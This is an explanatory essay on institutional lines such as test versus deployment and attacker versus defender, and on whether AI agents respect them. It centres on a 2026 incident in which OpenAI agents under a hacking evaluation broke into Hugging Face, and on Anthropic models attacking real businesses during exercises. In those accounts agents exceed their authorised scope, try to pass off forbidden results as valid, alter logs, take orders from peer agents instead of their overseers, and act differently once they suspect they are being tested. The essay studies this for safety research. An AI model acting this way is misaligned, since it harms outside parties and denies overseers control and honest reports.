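# Institutional distinctions such as test versus deployment and attacker versus defender, and whether AI agents can respect them

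## What institutional distinctions are, and what it means for an agent to respect one

An institutional distinction is a line between kinds of activity that exists because an institution treats them differently. Courts, companies, universities and testing laboratories depend on such lines, though the activities on either side often look the same. Suppose someone runs an exploit, a piece of code that uses a flaw in software to make it do something its makers did not intend, against a server. If the server is part of a computer security exam, she is answering an exam question. If its owner hired her to look for weaknesses, she is doing paid work. If nobody gave her permission, she is probably committing a crime. The commands and the server's replies may be identical in all three cases. The difference is whether she was enrolled in the exam, hired by the owner or acting without permission, and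 nobody could determine that by examining the server.

AI agents now run exploits too, and do much other work that institutions used to give only to people. An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, such as a browser or a shell (a program for typing commands to a computer). Whether agents can respect distinctions that have no physical mark became a pressing question in July 2026, when models being tested at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the break-in.

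### Facts that hold by acceptance

The best-known account of how such distinctions exist comes from the philosopher John Searle, who restated it in an essay for Argumenta's *The Background of Constitutive Rules* (2018). What Searle calls brute facts, such as the Earth being about 93 million miles from the Sun, hold whether or not there are any institutions. Institutional facts, such as a piece of paper being a $20 bill or Searle being a professor at Berkeley, hold only within a system of rules. They have the form "X counts as Y in context C". *The Construction of Social Reality*, an exchange over Searle's theory, applies this form to a dollar bill: X is a piece of paper with green printing, Y is the dollar bill, and C might be a bank in Miami. For the exploit, X is the running of the code, and C determines whether Y is an exam answer, a service or an offence.

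Searle also separates two kinds of rule. Regulative rules govern something people would do anyway, as the rule to keep right governs driving in America. Constitutive rules create the activity they govern. Without the rules of chess, pushing a carved piece of wood one square forward would not be a move. The instructions given to AI agents usually look regulative ("do not attack systems outside the exercise"), but each depends on a constitutive rule that fixes what counts as outside. An agent that has the constitutive rule wrong can therefore obey the prohibition as it understands it and still break it.

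Institutional facts depend on human acceptance, but Searle insists that statements about them can be objectively true or false. A person who takes a $20 bill for a bus ticket is mistaken. Institutional facts can also build on one another. In Searle's example, uttering a sentence counts as making a promise, some promises count as legal obligations, and some of those obligations count as getting married. Permission to attack a server is layered in the same way. A signature counts as agreeing to a contract, the contract counts as authorisation, and the authorisation turns an intrusion into a service. The fact that determines whether an attack is permitted may be several layers removed from anything an agent can observe on the machine.

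Searle thinks that constitutive rules require language. His dog Tarski learned to come when called, but nobody could teach Tarski to vote. Language models obviously meet that requirement in some sense, but *The Democratic Ontology Deficit* (2026), which applies Searle's theory to them, contends that fluency is not enough to grasp facts of this sort. A model can reproduce the way an official speaks without reliably tracking how the official's role changes which actions are legitimate. An older thought experiment by Hubert Schwyzer, which the editors of the Argumenta issue retell, points to a related gap. In Schwyzer's imaginary Ruritania, a priest enacts a game of chess once a year to learn the will of the gods. If white mates black, the crops will flourish. The priest keeps every rule of chess, yet nobody wins or loses, because the Ruritanians have no idea that chess is a game. Similarly,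 an agent could follow every written rule of an examination without treating it as an attempt to find out what the candidate can do. Both arguments describe possible failures, and only observation can settle how often they occur in the agents people now use.

### Five lines

Five distinctions of this kind matter most for AI agents.

| Distinction | What it separates | Who draws the line | What normally marks it |
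|---|---|---|---|
| Test or deployment | Work staged to measure a system; work with real users and consequences | The developer or an outside evaluator | A separate computing environment, invented names and data, a sentence in the instructions |
| Inside or outside | Systems the agent may use for its task; everything else | The network's owner and whoever sets the task | Firewalls, accounts, passwords, a list of permitted systems |
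| Data or instruction | Text the agent should read; text it should obey | The developer, and the business that deploys the agent | Where the text comes from: the operator, the user, a web page, an email |
| Valid result or cheat | Success by the means the task is there to test; a pass by some other route | The author of the test or task | Written rules, a marking program, often only shared understanding |
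| Attacker or defender | A technique used without the owner's permission; the same technique used with it | The system's owner, backed by legislators and courts | A contract, a letter of authorisation, proof of identity |

The signs of a line listed in the last column can be missing or wrong without changing where the line is. For example, a hole in a firewall does not bring the rest of the internet within an agent's scope, meaning the systems, people and methods it has authority to use for its task. *AI Space Physics* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) counts a component as inside an institution only if the institution can set the policy it runs under, can halt or revoke it, and has a guaranteed record of what it does at the boundary. This definition does not depend on network connections, so a cloud service that the institution can call but cannot shut down is not inside.

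### How developers build and test agents

A model here is a large neural network that takes in text and produces text. A developer turns it into an agent by adding software that runs the commands the model writes and returns the results, so that the model can write the next command. Much of an agent's skill comes from reinforcement learning. The developer gives the model many tasks, a program scores each attempt with a number called the reward, and training makes the behavior that earned high rewards more likely. The reward is only a proxy for what the developer wants. OpenAI describes a program that learned to play a boat-racing game by collecting the same targets over and over instead of finishing the course. Earning a reward or passing a test in a way the designers did not intend is called reward hacking.

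An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, and developers usually run it before release. Agents take many of these tests in a sandbox, a computing environment intended to be sealed off from other systems. Computer security evaluations usually use capture-the-flag tasks, hacking exercises in which the agent proves success by retrieving a hidden piece of data, the flag. A scorer, which may be a simple program or another model, then decides whether the submission passes. If the scorer only compares the submitted flag with the correct one, it reports the institutional fact that the agent passed after checking only the brute fact that the flags match. It therefore cannot distinguish a successful break-in from an answer that the agent found on the internet.

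Researchers who want to know why an agent did something often read its chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. This is useful evidence, but the written reasoning may not match what drives the action. A safety classifier is a separate model that watches requests or actions and blocks or flags the dangerous ones. Companies run these classifiers around the models they sell, but frequently turn them off for tests of dangerous skills. OpenAI (2026) explains in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* that the purpose is to measure underlying capability. If the model refuses to attempt a break-in, or a classifier cuts the attempt short, the tester can't tell whether the model could have succeeded, and the developer needs to know that to decide how strong the released product's safeguards must be. The practice is reasonable, but it means that in a test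 of hacking ability the agent has instructions to attack something, fewer safeguards than any customer's copy, and sometimes a live internet connection. Keeping the attack inside the exercise then depends largely on the sandbox and the agent's own judgement.

### Recognise, weigh, be bound

To respect a distinction, an agent has to meet three conditions. It has to recognise which side of the distinction it is on. It has to weigh that fact, so that being on the wrong side counts against an action. And it has to be bound, meaning that something stops it if it goes ahead anyway.

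A locksmith who opens a flat for the tenant's former husband, believing him to be the tenant, fails to recognise the situation and would have refused had he known. Something similar happened when Irregular, a company that tests models for OpenAI, set up a capture-the-flag exercise whose fictional target happened to share its name with a real website. The testers had told the model that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The model broke into the real site, apparently believing it was part of the exercise. Nearly everything the model knew supported that mistake, so the testers' failure to mark the boundary of the exercise mattered as much as the model's failure to recognise it.

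The treasurer of a club who borrows from its account to pay her rent, and means to put the money back by Friday, has no such excuse. She knows whose money it is but gives that fact too little weight. She should have treated her obligation as Searle's account of promises describes it, as a reason to act that does not depend on her other inclinations. Such a reason can still be outweighed, and a driver who speeds to a hospital with a dying passenger may have weighed the speed limit properly. In the July incident, one agent wrote in its chain of thought, which OpenAI published, that the attack on Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and continued "Yet goal solution." If those words reflect what moved the agent, it recognised the distinction but gave it hardly any weight.

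Finally, suppose a man drives to work after a court has suspended his licence. He knows about the ban and does not care, and nothing stops the car from starting. Whether a rule binds an agent depends mostly on the agent's surroundings, so counting this as part of respect stretches the everyday word. A locked door binds a prisoner to the rule against leaving even if he has no respect for it. The wider meaning is useful because institutions have always combined the three. They tolerate a good deal of bad judgement where controls are strong, and use fewer controls where they trust people. Separating the three also helps in choosing a remedy, since clearer labels would have helped the locksmith but not the treasurer.

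### Three ways a line can hold

Computer scientists were working on the last of these problems long before language models existed. The field of normative multi-agent systems studies how obligations, permissions and prohibitions can coordinate autonomous programs whose inner workings the institution may not know. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (2024) sorts the field's methods by whether the enforcer is a single authority, some of the other agents, or the agent itself. For the lines in the table, it is more useful to sort methods by how they prevent or respond to breaches. The actor may have internalised the rule and so not attempt a breach. Otherwise, somebody can detect and punish the breach, which the field calls enforcement, or the environment can make it impossible, which the field calls regimentation.

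In *Normative Multi-Agent Programs and Their Logics*, Dastani, Grossi and colleagues illustrate the difference with a short program for a railway station. The program keeps a list of brute facts (the passenger is on the platform, the passenger has no ticket) and applies counts-as rules, which put Searle's formula in executable form. Being on the platform without a ticket counts as a violation of type viol₁, and a sanction rule enforces the norm by imposing a fine of ten euros. Being on the train without a ticket counts as viol⊥, which the system never allows to hold. Before any action takes effect, the system works out the state that would follow and blocks the action if that state contains viol⊥, as a ticket gate would.

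With chess as their example, Grossi, Aldewereld and Dignum, in *Ubi Lex, Ibi Poena*, draw out what each choice costs. A chess program accepts only legal moves, so nobody can move a rook like a bishop, and from the player's point of view the rule is just a fact about the world. Over a wooden board a player can make any move she likes, and a referee has to notice and order her to take it back. But the referee's duties are norms too, and the referee may neglect them, so a contest needs a committee to annul badly refereed games, and so on upwards. They put the point in a formula:

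Implement(S) = Enforce(S \ Regiment(S))

Here S is the set of norms the institution wants to put into effect. Removing the norms it has regimented, then adding norms that require someone to check for breaches and someone to react, produces a new set that must be implemented in turn. The regress ends only at a level where everything is regimented or where the institution lets breaches pass. They thought one level would be enough in software, because the designer programs the referee and can rely on it, but they noted that this assumption might become obsolete. It already looks weaker where the referee is itself a language model.

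*Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015) notes that regimenting every norm is often difficult or impossible. It can also be undesirable. *Governing Governance* (2017) gives the case of a driver who needs to break the speed limit in an emergency, and Grossi and colleagues imagine a postal service that prevents the delivery of damaged goods by making every addressee open the parcel in front of the carrier. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) adds that some rules cannot be regimented even in principle. If a rule concerns a physical state, such as the temperature of a room, a system can refuse to execute a bad command but cannot make the bad state impossible. Regimentation is also difficult for agents that can write and run their own code. The chess program works because its designers listed every possible move. Nobody has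 such a list for a shell, so a sandbox barrier regiments only the routes its builders thought of, and an agent may find a way around it.

Where it works, internalisation takes the fewest resources of the three, and developers attempt it through training and written instructions. In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) apply to these methods a distinction that the political economist Elinor Ostrom drew with Sue Crawford between norms, which are statements of what one must do, and rules, which add a penalty for not doing it (an "or else"). Training and written instructions supply only norms. People often follow norms out of moral commitment or concern for their reputation. AI systems may lack any reliable counterpart to these motives, so Pierucci and colleagues conclude that institutions for AI should rest on formal sanctions alone.

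That conclusion goes further than the premise allows, because a sanction's effect also depends on how the agent responds to it. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), agents compete for reward and can report one another for breaking the norms. In the simplest version, a reported agent drops out and earns nothing more. This penalty can deter an agent whose choices respond to future reward, but it has little effect on one that expects to finish its single task and stop. Researchers also can't tell from a model's design how it will respond. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) points out that the older field could assume a known mechanism for following norms because the experimenters had built the agents, whereas with language models, as with animals, the mechanism may be unknown.

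Experiments can test what makes a distinction hold. For *Where Reliability Lives*, Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026) built a simulated settlement in which a ledger checks every attempted act against the state of the world and either accepts it or refuses it with a reason. They removed parts of the native agents' machinery, killed agents in the middle of tasks, fed them false testimony, and finally replaced them all with a language model. Behaviour changed a great deal. One false report led agents that trusted its source into roughly nine hundred futile actions per run. But the five properties that the team had fixed in advance held in every run, including that the ledger never accepts a false claim to have finished a job. The language model submitted 2,581 claims of completion, and none was false. The ledger's refusals are better evidence of regimentation than these true claims, because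 it turned away all 5,455 attempts that followed from the false testimony. Marsden and colleagues caution that their agents were confused, damaged or misinformed, and that none was a capable agent searching for a way around the ledger.

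## The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of July 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, about 700 AI agents under test at OpenAI took part in breaking into Hugging Face's systems. Nobody at OpenAI had asked them to. The agents were taking a test of their hacking ability, and most of them seem to have joined the attack to try to learn how the test was scored.

Most of what outsiders know comes from the two companies and one independent inquiry. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew who had attacked it. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) the same day. It carried out the inquiry with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

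### The exam and its setting

The exam, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, an agent must retrieve a flag by exploiting a known flaw in a piece of software. The instructions warned that an agent would fail if it used any other approach, including a different flaw. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible to solve using the specified flaw.

OpenAI ran each agent in a sandbox without direct internet access. The agents still had to install software, so OpenAI let them fetch it from Artifactory, a JFrog product that OpenAI hosted on its own servers. Artifactory could reach the internet because it had to download software before passing it on. All the agents shared one copy of Artifactory, which did not hide one user's activity from another.

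About 95% of the agents in the attack ran an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained for persistence and for working with other agents. The rest ran OpenAI's publicly sold model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with its cybersecurity classifiers turned off.

### Warnings in May and June

OpenAI traces the incident back to training runs in the spring. On 8 May an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files behind links it couldn't open. It tried and failed to reach them through Artifactory, but happened to leave a file there. Four days later another agent needed a missing protein database file and guessed that a different agent might have a copy. It left a note in Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents came across such notes and added their own. They could do this without breaking in because OpenAI had given them all the same credentials for fetching software. By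 26 May agents had also found a way to make Artifactory contact the internet for them, relying partly on the notes.

An internal team noticed both the messages and the forbidden internet access at about this time. But OpenAI says the leaders who handled a security incident in early July did not see the significance of this activity.

On 26 June agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator rights over Artifactory. The next day a monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to see which ones answer. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and worked out that the agents were using Artifactory to leave messages and to reach other parts of the network. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

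OpenAI does not give their reasons. One plausible explanation is that people expect a hacking exam to produce hacking, so the activity stopped looking like an intrusion once they knew it came from the exam. But the exam allowed agents to attack only their assigned targets, and Artifactory was not one of them, so activity caused by the exam could still fall outside what it allowed.

The agents continued for another week. Late on 4 July their traffic overwhelmed Artifactory, and it stopped working. Responders found an unauthorised user account and other signs that someone had administrator-level control. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the routes they knew about and set up a fresh copy, which wiped the messages. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. It now concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

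### The message board

The fresh copy of Artifactory had no notes, but the research model had been trained while the old notes were there. Within a day of the restart, its agents found another way to leave messages.

The main message board began with an agent that later called itself PHASEONE10841. It had concluded that its task was impossible because the flaw it had to exploit could not reveal the flag. It had also noticed that it could create folders in Artifactory and that many other agents were using the same service, so it created a folder late on 8 July and named it with a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. One wrote in its chain of thought, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board." By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

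Within hours of the board's creation, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without exploiting anything. METR understands that they could have submitted it and received a perfect score, since OpenAI's scorer did not check how an agent had obtained its flag. But the agents had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that a scorer would check the record of each run and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw, so they looked for ways to make a forbidden result pass as a valid one. They understood the rule correctly but were wrong to think it was enforced. Some agents also altered records of their own actions, mostly in small tests, although OpenAI maintains that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see.

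On the morning of 9 July, an agent with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger computing budget found the board. PHASEONE10841 handed over its notes, and the newcomer began to organise the work. It sent hundreds of assignments, roughly a tenth of those on the board while it was active. The agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. In METR's random sample of 30 agents, 9 had at some point received work that originated with this coordinator.

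### The attack

Agents looked to Hugging Face, which hosts datasets, for records of earlier exam runs that would show how the scorer worked. On 10 July one of them found Hugging Face credentials that somebody had left exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. OpenAI counts 14 sets of credentials, while METR mentions only two that worked.

Early the next morning, a Saturday, the same agent uploaded a malicious dataset that made a Hugging Face server disclose private data. In the afternoon another agent, JAN183411, ran its own commands on one of the company's servers. By then, hundreds of agents had dropped other projects to help. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in.

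The agents used as their base a sandbox they had already broken into, which a customer of the cloud computing company Modal had rented to run a related hacking exam. From there they spread through Hugging Face's network. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 production servers, took full control of at least one machine, collected passwords and keys, and downloaded four private code repositories and some private datasets. They went from a single server process to administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of machines managed together) in less than 13 hours.

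At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running. All eleven agents that METR identified as the attack's main coordinators had stopped running by early that morning. METR suspects that an outside process killed the runs but does not know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July, before OpenAI had noticed the attack.

### Detection and disclosure

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion with its own AI-assisted monitoring. It then used AI agents to review more than 17,000 recorded events, after the hosted models it tried first refused the material. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous agent system had broken in and that it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It said it did not know which model the system used. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to find out whether the breach had affected its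 own data.

Meanwhile, agents had turned back to OpenAI's network. On 19 July they gained administrator access to a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. Some of these agents ran on a different internal model and used keys and code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory. A monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity. Staff again traced the activity to ExploitGym, and this time they began to shut the runs down.

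On 20 July the responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own investigation, and that the address of OpenAI's Artifactory service had appeared in its records. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

Both companies treated the event as an accident. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, as believing there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. A week later Hugging Face published a detailed technical timeline, and Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, called the events in that timeline an "accidental cyberattack". The breach was accidental in that nobody at OpenAI wanted it, but the agents broke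 in on purpose, and many of them wrote down their reasons.

### What the agents wrote when they joined

METR found no agent that had concluded hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of its task, and many wrote that it was not. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that an "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope" but explained why it would go on anyway: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

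These agents seem to have recognised the line but given it too little weight, so clearer labels would have added little to what they had already written down. It is uncertain how many of the 700 reasoned this way, because METR checked only between 10 and 30 transcripts (records of individual agents' runs) for it.

A few agents showed more restraint. One read about the attack, judged it malicious and did not take part. Another found that it could restart or delete Hugging Face's servers and chose not to on ethical grounds, although it went on using credentials it had no right to. METR searched all its transcripts for agents that tried to alert a human and found none. Between three and six agents considered doing so. Some of them decided that reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to reach anyone but did not look for one. Some agents reported problems to the message board instead,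 as though it were the proper authority.

To find out why the attackers wanted to get into Hugging Face, METR had AI agents read the transcripts of 100 attackers that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, and 89 showed an interest in finding solutions or records of other runs. Helping other agents came up in 21 cases. In this analysis, the main motive was understanding the scorer for about 60 attackers and finding solutions or other agents' runs for about 30.

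OpenAI initially described its models as "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym", and its technical report still presents the attack mainly as an attempt to steal answers. METR's interpretation fits the order of events better, because the agents could already calculate every flag and many were confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution to steal. Still, the two motives are hard to separate, since the record of a successful run might have shown both a solution and how the scorer treated it.

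Stricter scoring might not have kept the agents within bounds. They already believed that the scorer was stricter than it was, and this belief helped drive the attack. If they had thought a correct flag was enough, many could have submitted a flag days earlier. They would still have cheated, but they would have had less reason to break into another company. An agent with an impossible task could either deceive the scorer it imagined or admit failure, and these agents rarely gave up.

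### The rules they made for one another

The agents developed rules for coordinating with each other while they were breaking OpenAI's rules. An agent could claim ownership of a shared resource, post HOLD to make the others wait, or VETO a proposal. METR counted 3,810 coordination messages on the board between 7 and 13 July.

In one case, a team of agents had prepared an easier replacement for an exam target, hoping that OpenAI's system would load it. They had agreed that only one agent, which METR calls B, could write the file to the shared store. The file disappeared, and B did not answer. A teammate, D, had a spare copy but asked itself, "Is violating single writer worse than missing?" It looked up what another agent had done in a similar situation, announced a countdown to allow for a veto, and uploaded the copy when none came. When B returned, it thanked D for taking over.

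In a second, stranger case, an agent found the login for an email account in a sandbox that agents had hacked on Modal. It considered writing to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but worried that this would amount to social engineering (manipulating a person to get into a system) and asked the board for consent. Another agent vetoed the plan for that reason, and the first one dropped it, even though both were working with the hacked machine.

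The system was unreliable. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky step and took their silence as approval. OpenAI quotes an agent's complaint that its peers "ignored our pause requests." On 13 July one agent impersonated another by mistake and set off an action that nobody wanted. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically so that others could check who had written them. By the end of that day 19 agents had published keys and signed 429 messages. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed order without checking the signature.

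Some agents treated the board's permission as if it were OpenAI's. One agent that had gained access to credentials for a cloud service noted that there were no HOLDs and that the board did not prohibit using the credentials, and concluded that it was free to see what they gave access to. It considered whether it was allowed to use them, but it looked to the board for permission when it should have looked to OpenAI.

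This is strong evidence that these agents could follow rules that had no physical mark. A HOLD was only a word in a folder name, and any of them could have ignored it. Some even made sacrifices for the group. One agent, pressed to risk its own run in an experiment, reasoned, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective."

This does not show that they respected rules for their own sake. Most holds served a project that the agents shared, so obeying one only delayed their goal, whereas obeying OpenAI would have meant giving it up. Agents that volunteered for risky experiments often believed that they had already ruined their own chances of passing. Training may partly explain why agents treated requests from other agents as instructions, since a researcher pointed out to METR that they had learned to collaborate in certain settings. METR gives examples of compliance but no rate,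 so it is unclear how often the agents kept their own rules. The email veto is the best evidence that a rule could override a goal, because the agent gave up a promising route to data that it wanted.

### The limits of METR's inquiry

OpenAI limited METR's inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the first messages in May and the later break-in at OpenAI itself. OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions, which did not cover how training had produced the behaviour or whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate. OpenAI could also remove non-public information before publication, and it limited verbatim extracts from the chains of thought to thirty. METR says that, except where it notes otherwise, nothing important to its conclusions was lost. It received free use of OpenAI's models but no other payment. It acknowledges that its wish for companies to keep inviting outside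 investigators influenced some of its drafting and editing decisions.

Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them far too long for a person to read in that time, so they delegated much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. These agents made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. One described how an attacker had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent description, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. The researchers noticed no outright lies from Sol, but were not confident that they would have noticed any.

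These weaknesses affect some findings more than others. To check whether they had the right transcripts, the researchers drew 100 messages from the board at random. They traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and another six to a likely author, so the figures for agents and messages on the board are fairly reliable. The figure of 700 attackers depends on Sol's reading of the transcripts, but it is consistent with the surge of messages about Hugging Face on 11 July. The breakdown of motives is the least certain of the main results, because Sol did the sorting and the researchers had no time to check it carefully.

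### The five distinctions in this case

| Distinction | How the agents crossed it | Why the line did not hold |
|---|---|---|
| Test or deployment | Agents taking an exam broke into live systems that served real users | In June, staff traced an alert to an evaluation and let the run continue |
| Inside or outside | They reached the internet through Artifactory and then used machines belonging to Hugging Face and to a customer of Modal | The sandboxes blocked direct connections but left a route through a shared service |
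| Data or instruction | They treated messages from unknown agents as assignments and orders | Nothing on the board established who had authority to give orders |
| Valid result or cheat | They tried to pass off flags that they had obtained by a forbidden route | The instructions ruled this out, but the scorer did not check for it |
| Attacker or defender | They used techniques that the exam allowed against its own targets on a company that had given no permission | Many agents recognised the lack of permission and went ahead, with OpenAI's classifiers turned off |

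## Test and deployment

A test of an AI model differs from its deployment in who bears the consequences and in which safeguards are running. A test should affect only the people who run it, whereas a deployed model's mistakes affect users and strangers. Developers who switch off a model's classifiers to test it for dangerous skills assume that the model can't reach anything it could damage. A model with the consequences of deployment usually has the safeguards of deployment too, but not always. Internal deployment, a developer's use of a model inside the company, has real consequences even if no customer ever sees the model. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had the worst combination, the safeguards of a test with the consequences of deployment.

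A model can mishandle the distinction between test and deployment in two ways. It may correctly recognise a test but give too much weight to being watched, so that it behaves better than it otherwise would and its results are misleadingly good. Or it may mistake the real world for a test and behave worse, harming people outside the test. A model that attacks real systems during an exercise seems to have made this second mistake, although Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, came to doubt that this fully explains what its own models did.

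### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, or its stated belief that it is. Researchers can read the chain of thought and count how often the model raises the possibility, or they can ask it afterwards what the exercise was for. These methods can give very different results. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, reports on simulated hacking challenges run to see whether models would attack outsiders. Claude Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as intended, in only 2% of its runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the purpose was, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time.

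The question may prompt the answer, so the higher figure probably overstates the model's awareness while it worked. But the lower figure misses any awareness the model did not write down. Apollo Research (2026), a group that tests models for deception, argues that outside testers need access to a model's internal workings to detect this unwritten awareness. The gap may be growing, because newer models can think more without writing it out. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's research, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

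Even written signs that a model suspects it is being tested have become very common. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that, in tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The figure for Mythos 5, which came out only about five months earlier, was 2%, but the two are not directly comparable because the tests may have differed.

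Even if a model considered the possibility that it was being tested, or believed it, that doesn't show that it acted differently as a result. To find out, researchers have to change what the model thinks about its situation and see what it does. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, did this with a honeypot, a task with a planted opportunity to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. When one added line told it that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, it cheated in 7%. The same line hardly affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. The result fits another observation in the same post. Fable 5.2 cheated on almost none of the honeypots in a larger collection, but it exploited flaws in an ordinary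 programming benchmark that nobody had built as a trap.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 25% of runs when it doesn't suspect a test and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 96% of test runs, testers will see it misbehave in 1% of them (4% × 25%). They would see the same rate from a model that misbehaves in 1% of runs whether or not it suspects a test, but after release the first model could misbehave up to 25 times as often as the second.

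Järviniemi and colleagues ran into this problem with real models. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of their simulated challenges. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3%, and the newer Claude Opus 5.5 in none. But the newer Anthropic models also suspected an alignment test far more often, so the researchers could not say how much of the decline came from better alignment. AISI gave a similar warning about its tests of whether models sabotage safety research.

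The same investigation separates evaluation awareness from simulation awareness, a model's belief that its surroundings are not real. The two can push behaviour in opposite directions. A model that suspects a test of its conduct has a reason to hold back, whereas one that suspects a test of its hacking skill, or thinks the people it is attacking do not exist, may feel free to continue. GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, and it attempted to deliver malicious code in 32%. It might behave better or worse with real targets. Models can also believe they are in a simulation when the work is real. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding of simulation awareness in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic.

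### The realism dilemma

More realistic tests are harder for models to detect, but they also make it harder for a model to notice when a test has accidentally begun to affect the real world. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) advises software developers to make tests more realistic, because inconsistent data or tool responses can give a test away. However, a feature is evidence that a situation is real only to the extent that it appears more often in reality than in tests. If every real website has a valid security certificate and only one simulated website in a hundred does, a valid certificate is strong evidence that a site is real. It stops being evidence once designers put valid certificates in all their simulations. A perfectly realistic test would measure behaviour perfectly, but it would leave the model no way to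 notice that its actions had real effects.

Models already argue this way, and sometimes draw conclusions the evidence doesn't support. In a separate incident at AISI, Mythos 5 attacked a real software maintainer. When Järviniemi and colleagues later asked the model about the maintainer, it argued, among other things, that the agreement of independent sources about the date was a sign of a high-quality simulation. They rightly call this argument invalid. Real sources nearly always agree, while simulated ones agree only if the designers were careful, so agreement is evidence against a simulation or, if the simulation is well designed, no evidence either way.

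Some testers avoid the problem of imitation by giving agents access to real systems. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute had given its agents internet access so they would have the same tools as a real attacker. This makes a capability test more accurate, but it also increases the harm a mistake can cause.

The dilemma is worse for alignment tests, which measure conduct, than for tests of skill, because telling a model that its alignment is being tested would make the results nearly useless. In a test of skill, the tester can tell the model that this is an exercise and list the permitted targets, because a model that knows it has permission is more likely to show what it can do. But the announcement helps only if it is true, and in four of Anthropic's hacking tests, part of the announcement was false.

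### Anthropic's four incidents

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic began to check whether its own models had done anything similar. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model might have reached the internet, and by the next day it had found three incidents. It disclosed them on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The search had missed some transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth incident while gathering material for METR. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. In September, Anthropic published a much longer assessment of all four incidents.

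All four took place in capture-the-flag exercises built by Irregular, the company whose exercise had also led an OpenAI model to a real website. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Nobody told the models which systems were in scope. Anthropic had turned off its cybersecurity safeguards, as is usual for such tests, though the models had been through their normal safety training. In each run, one agent worked alone for 10 to 34 hours.

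Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of someone who used a fictional company's chat application. After about 1,800 actions it had made no progress on the intended target, so it looked for anything else that belonged to the company and found a real business with nearly the same name. It downloaded the email addresses of the business's users, read private data, deleted an account and stopped only when it lost access. The model attacked this business in four runs. In its reasoning, it acknowledged that the site and its users were real.

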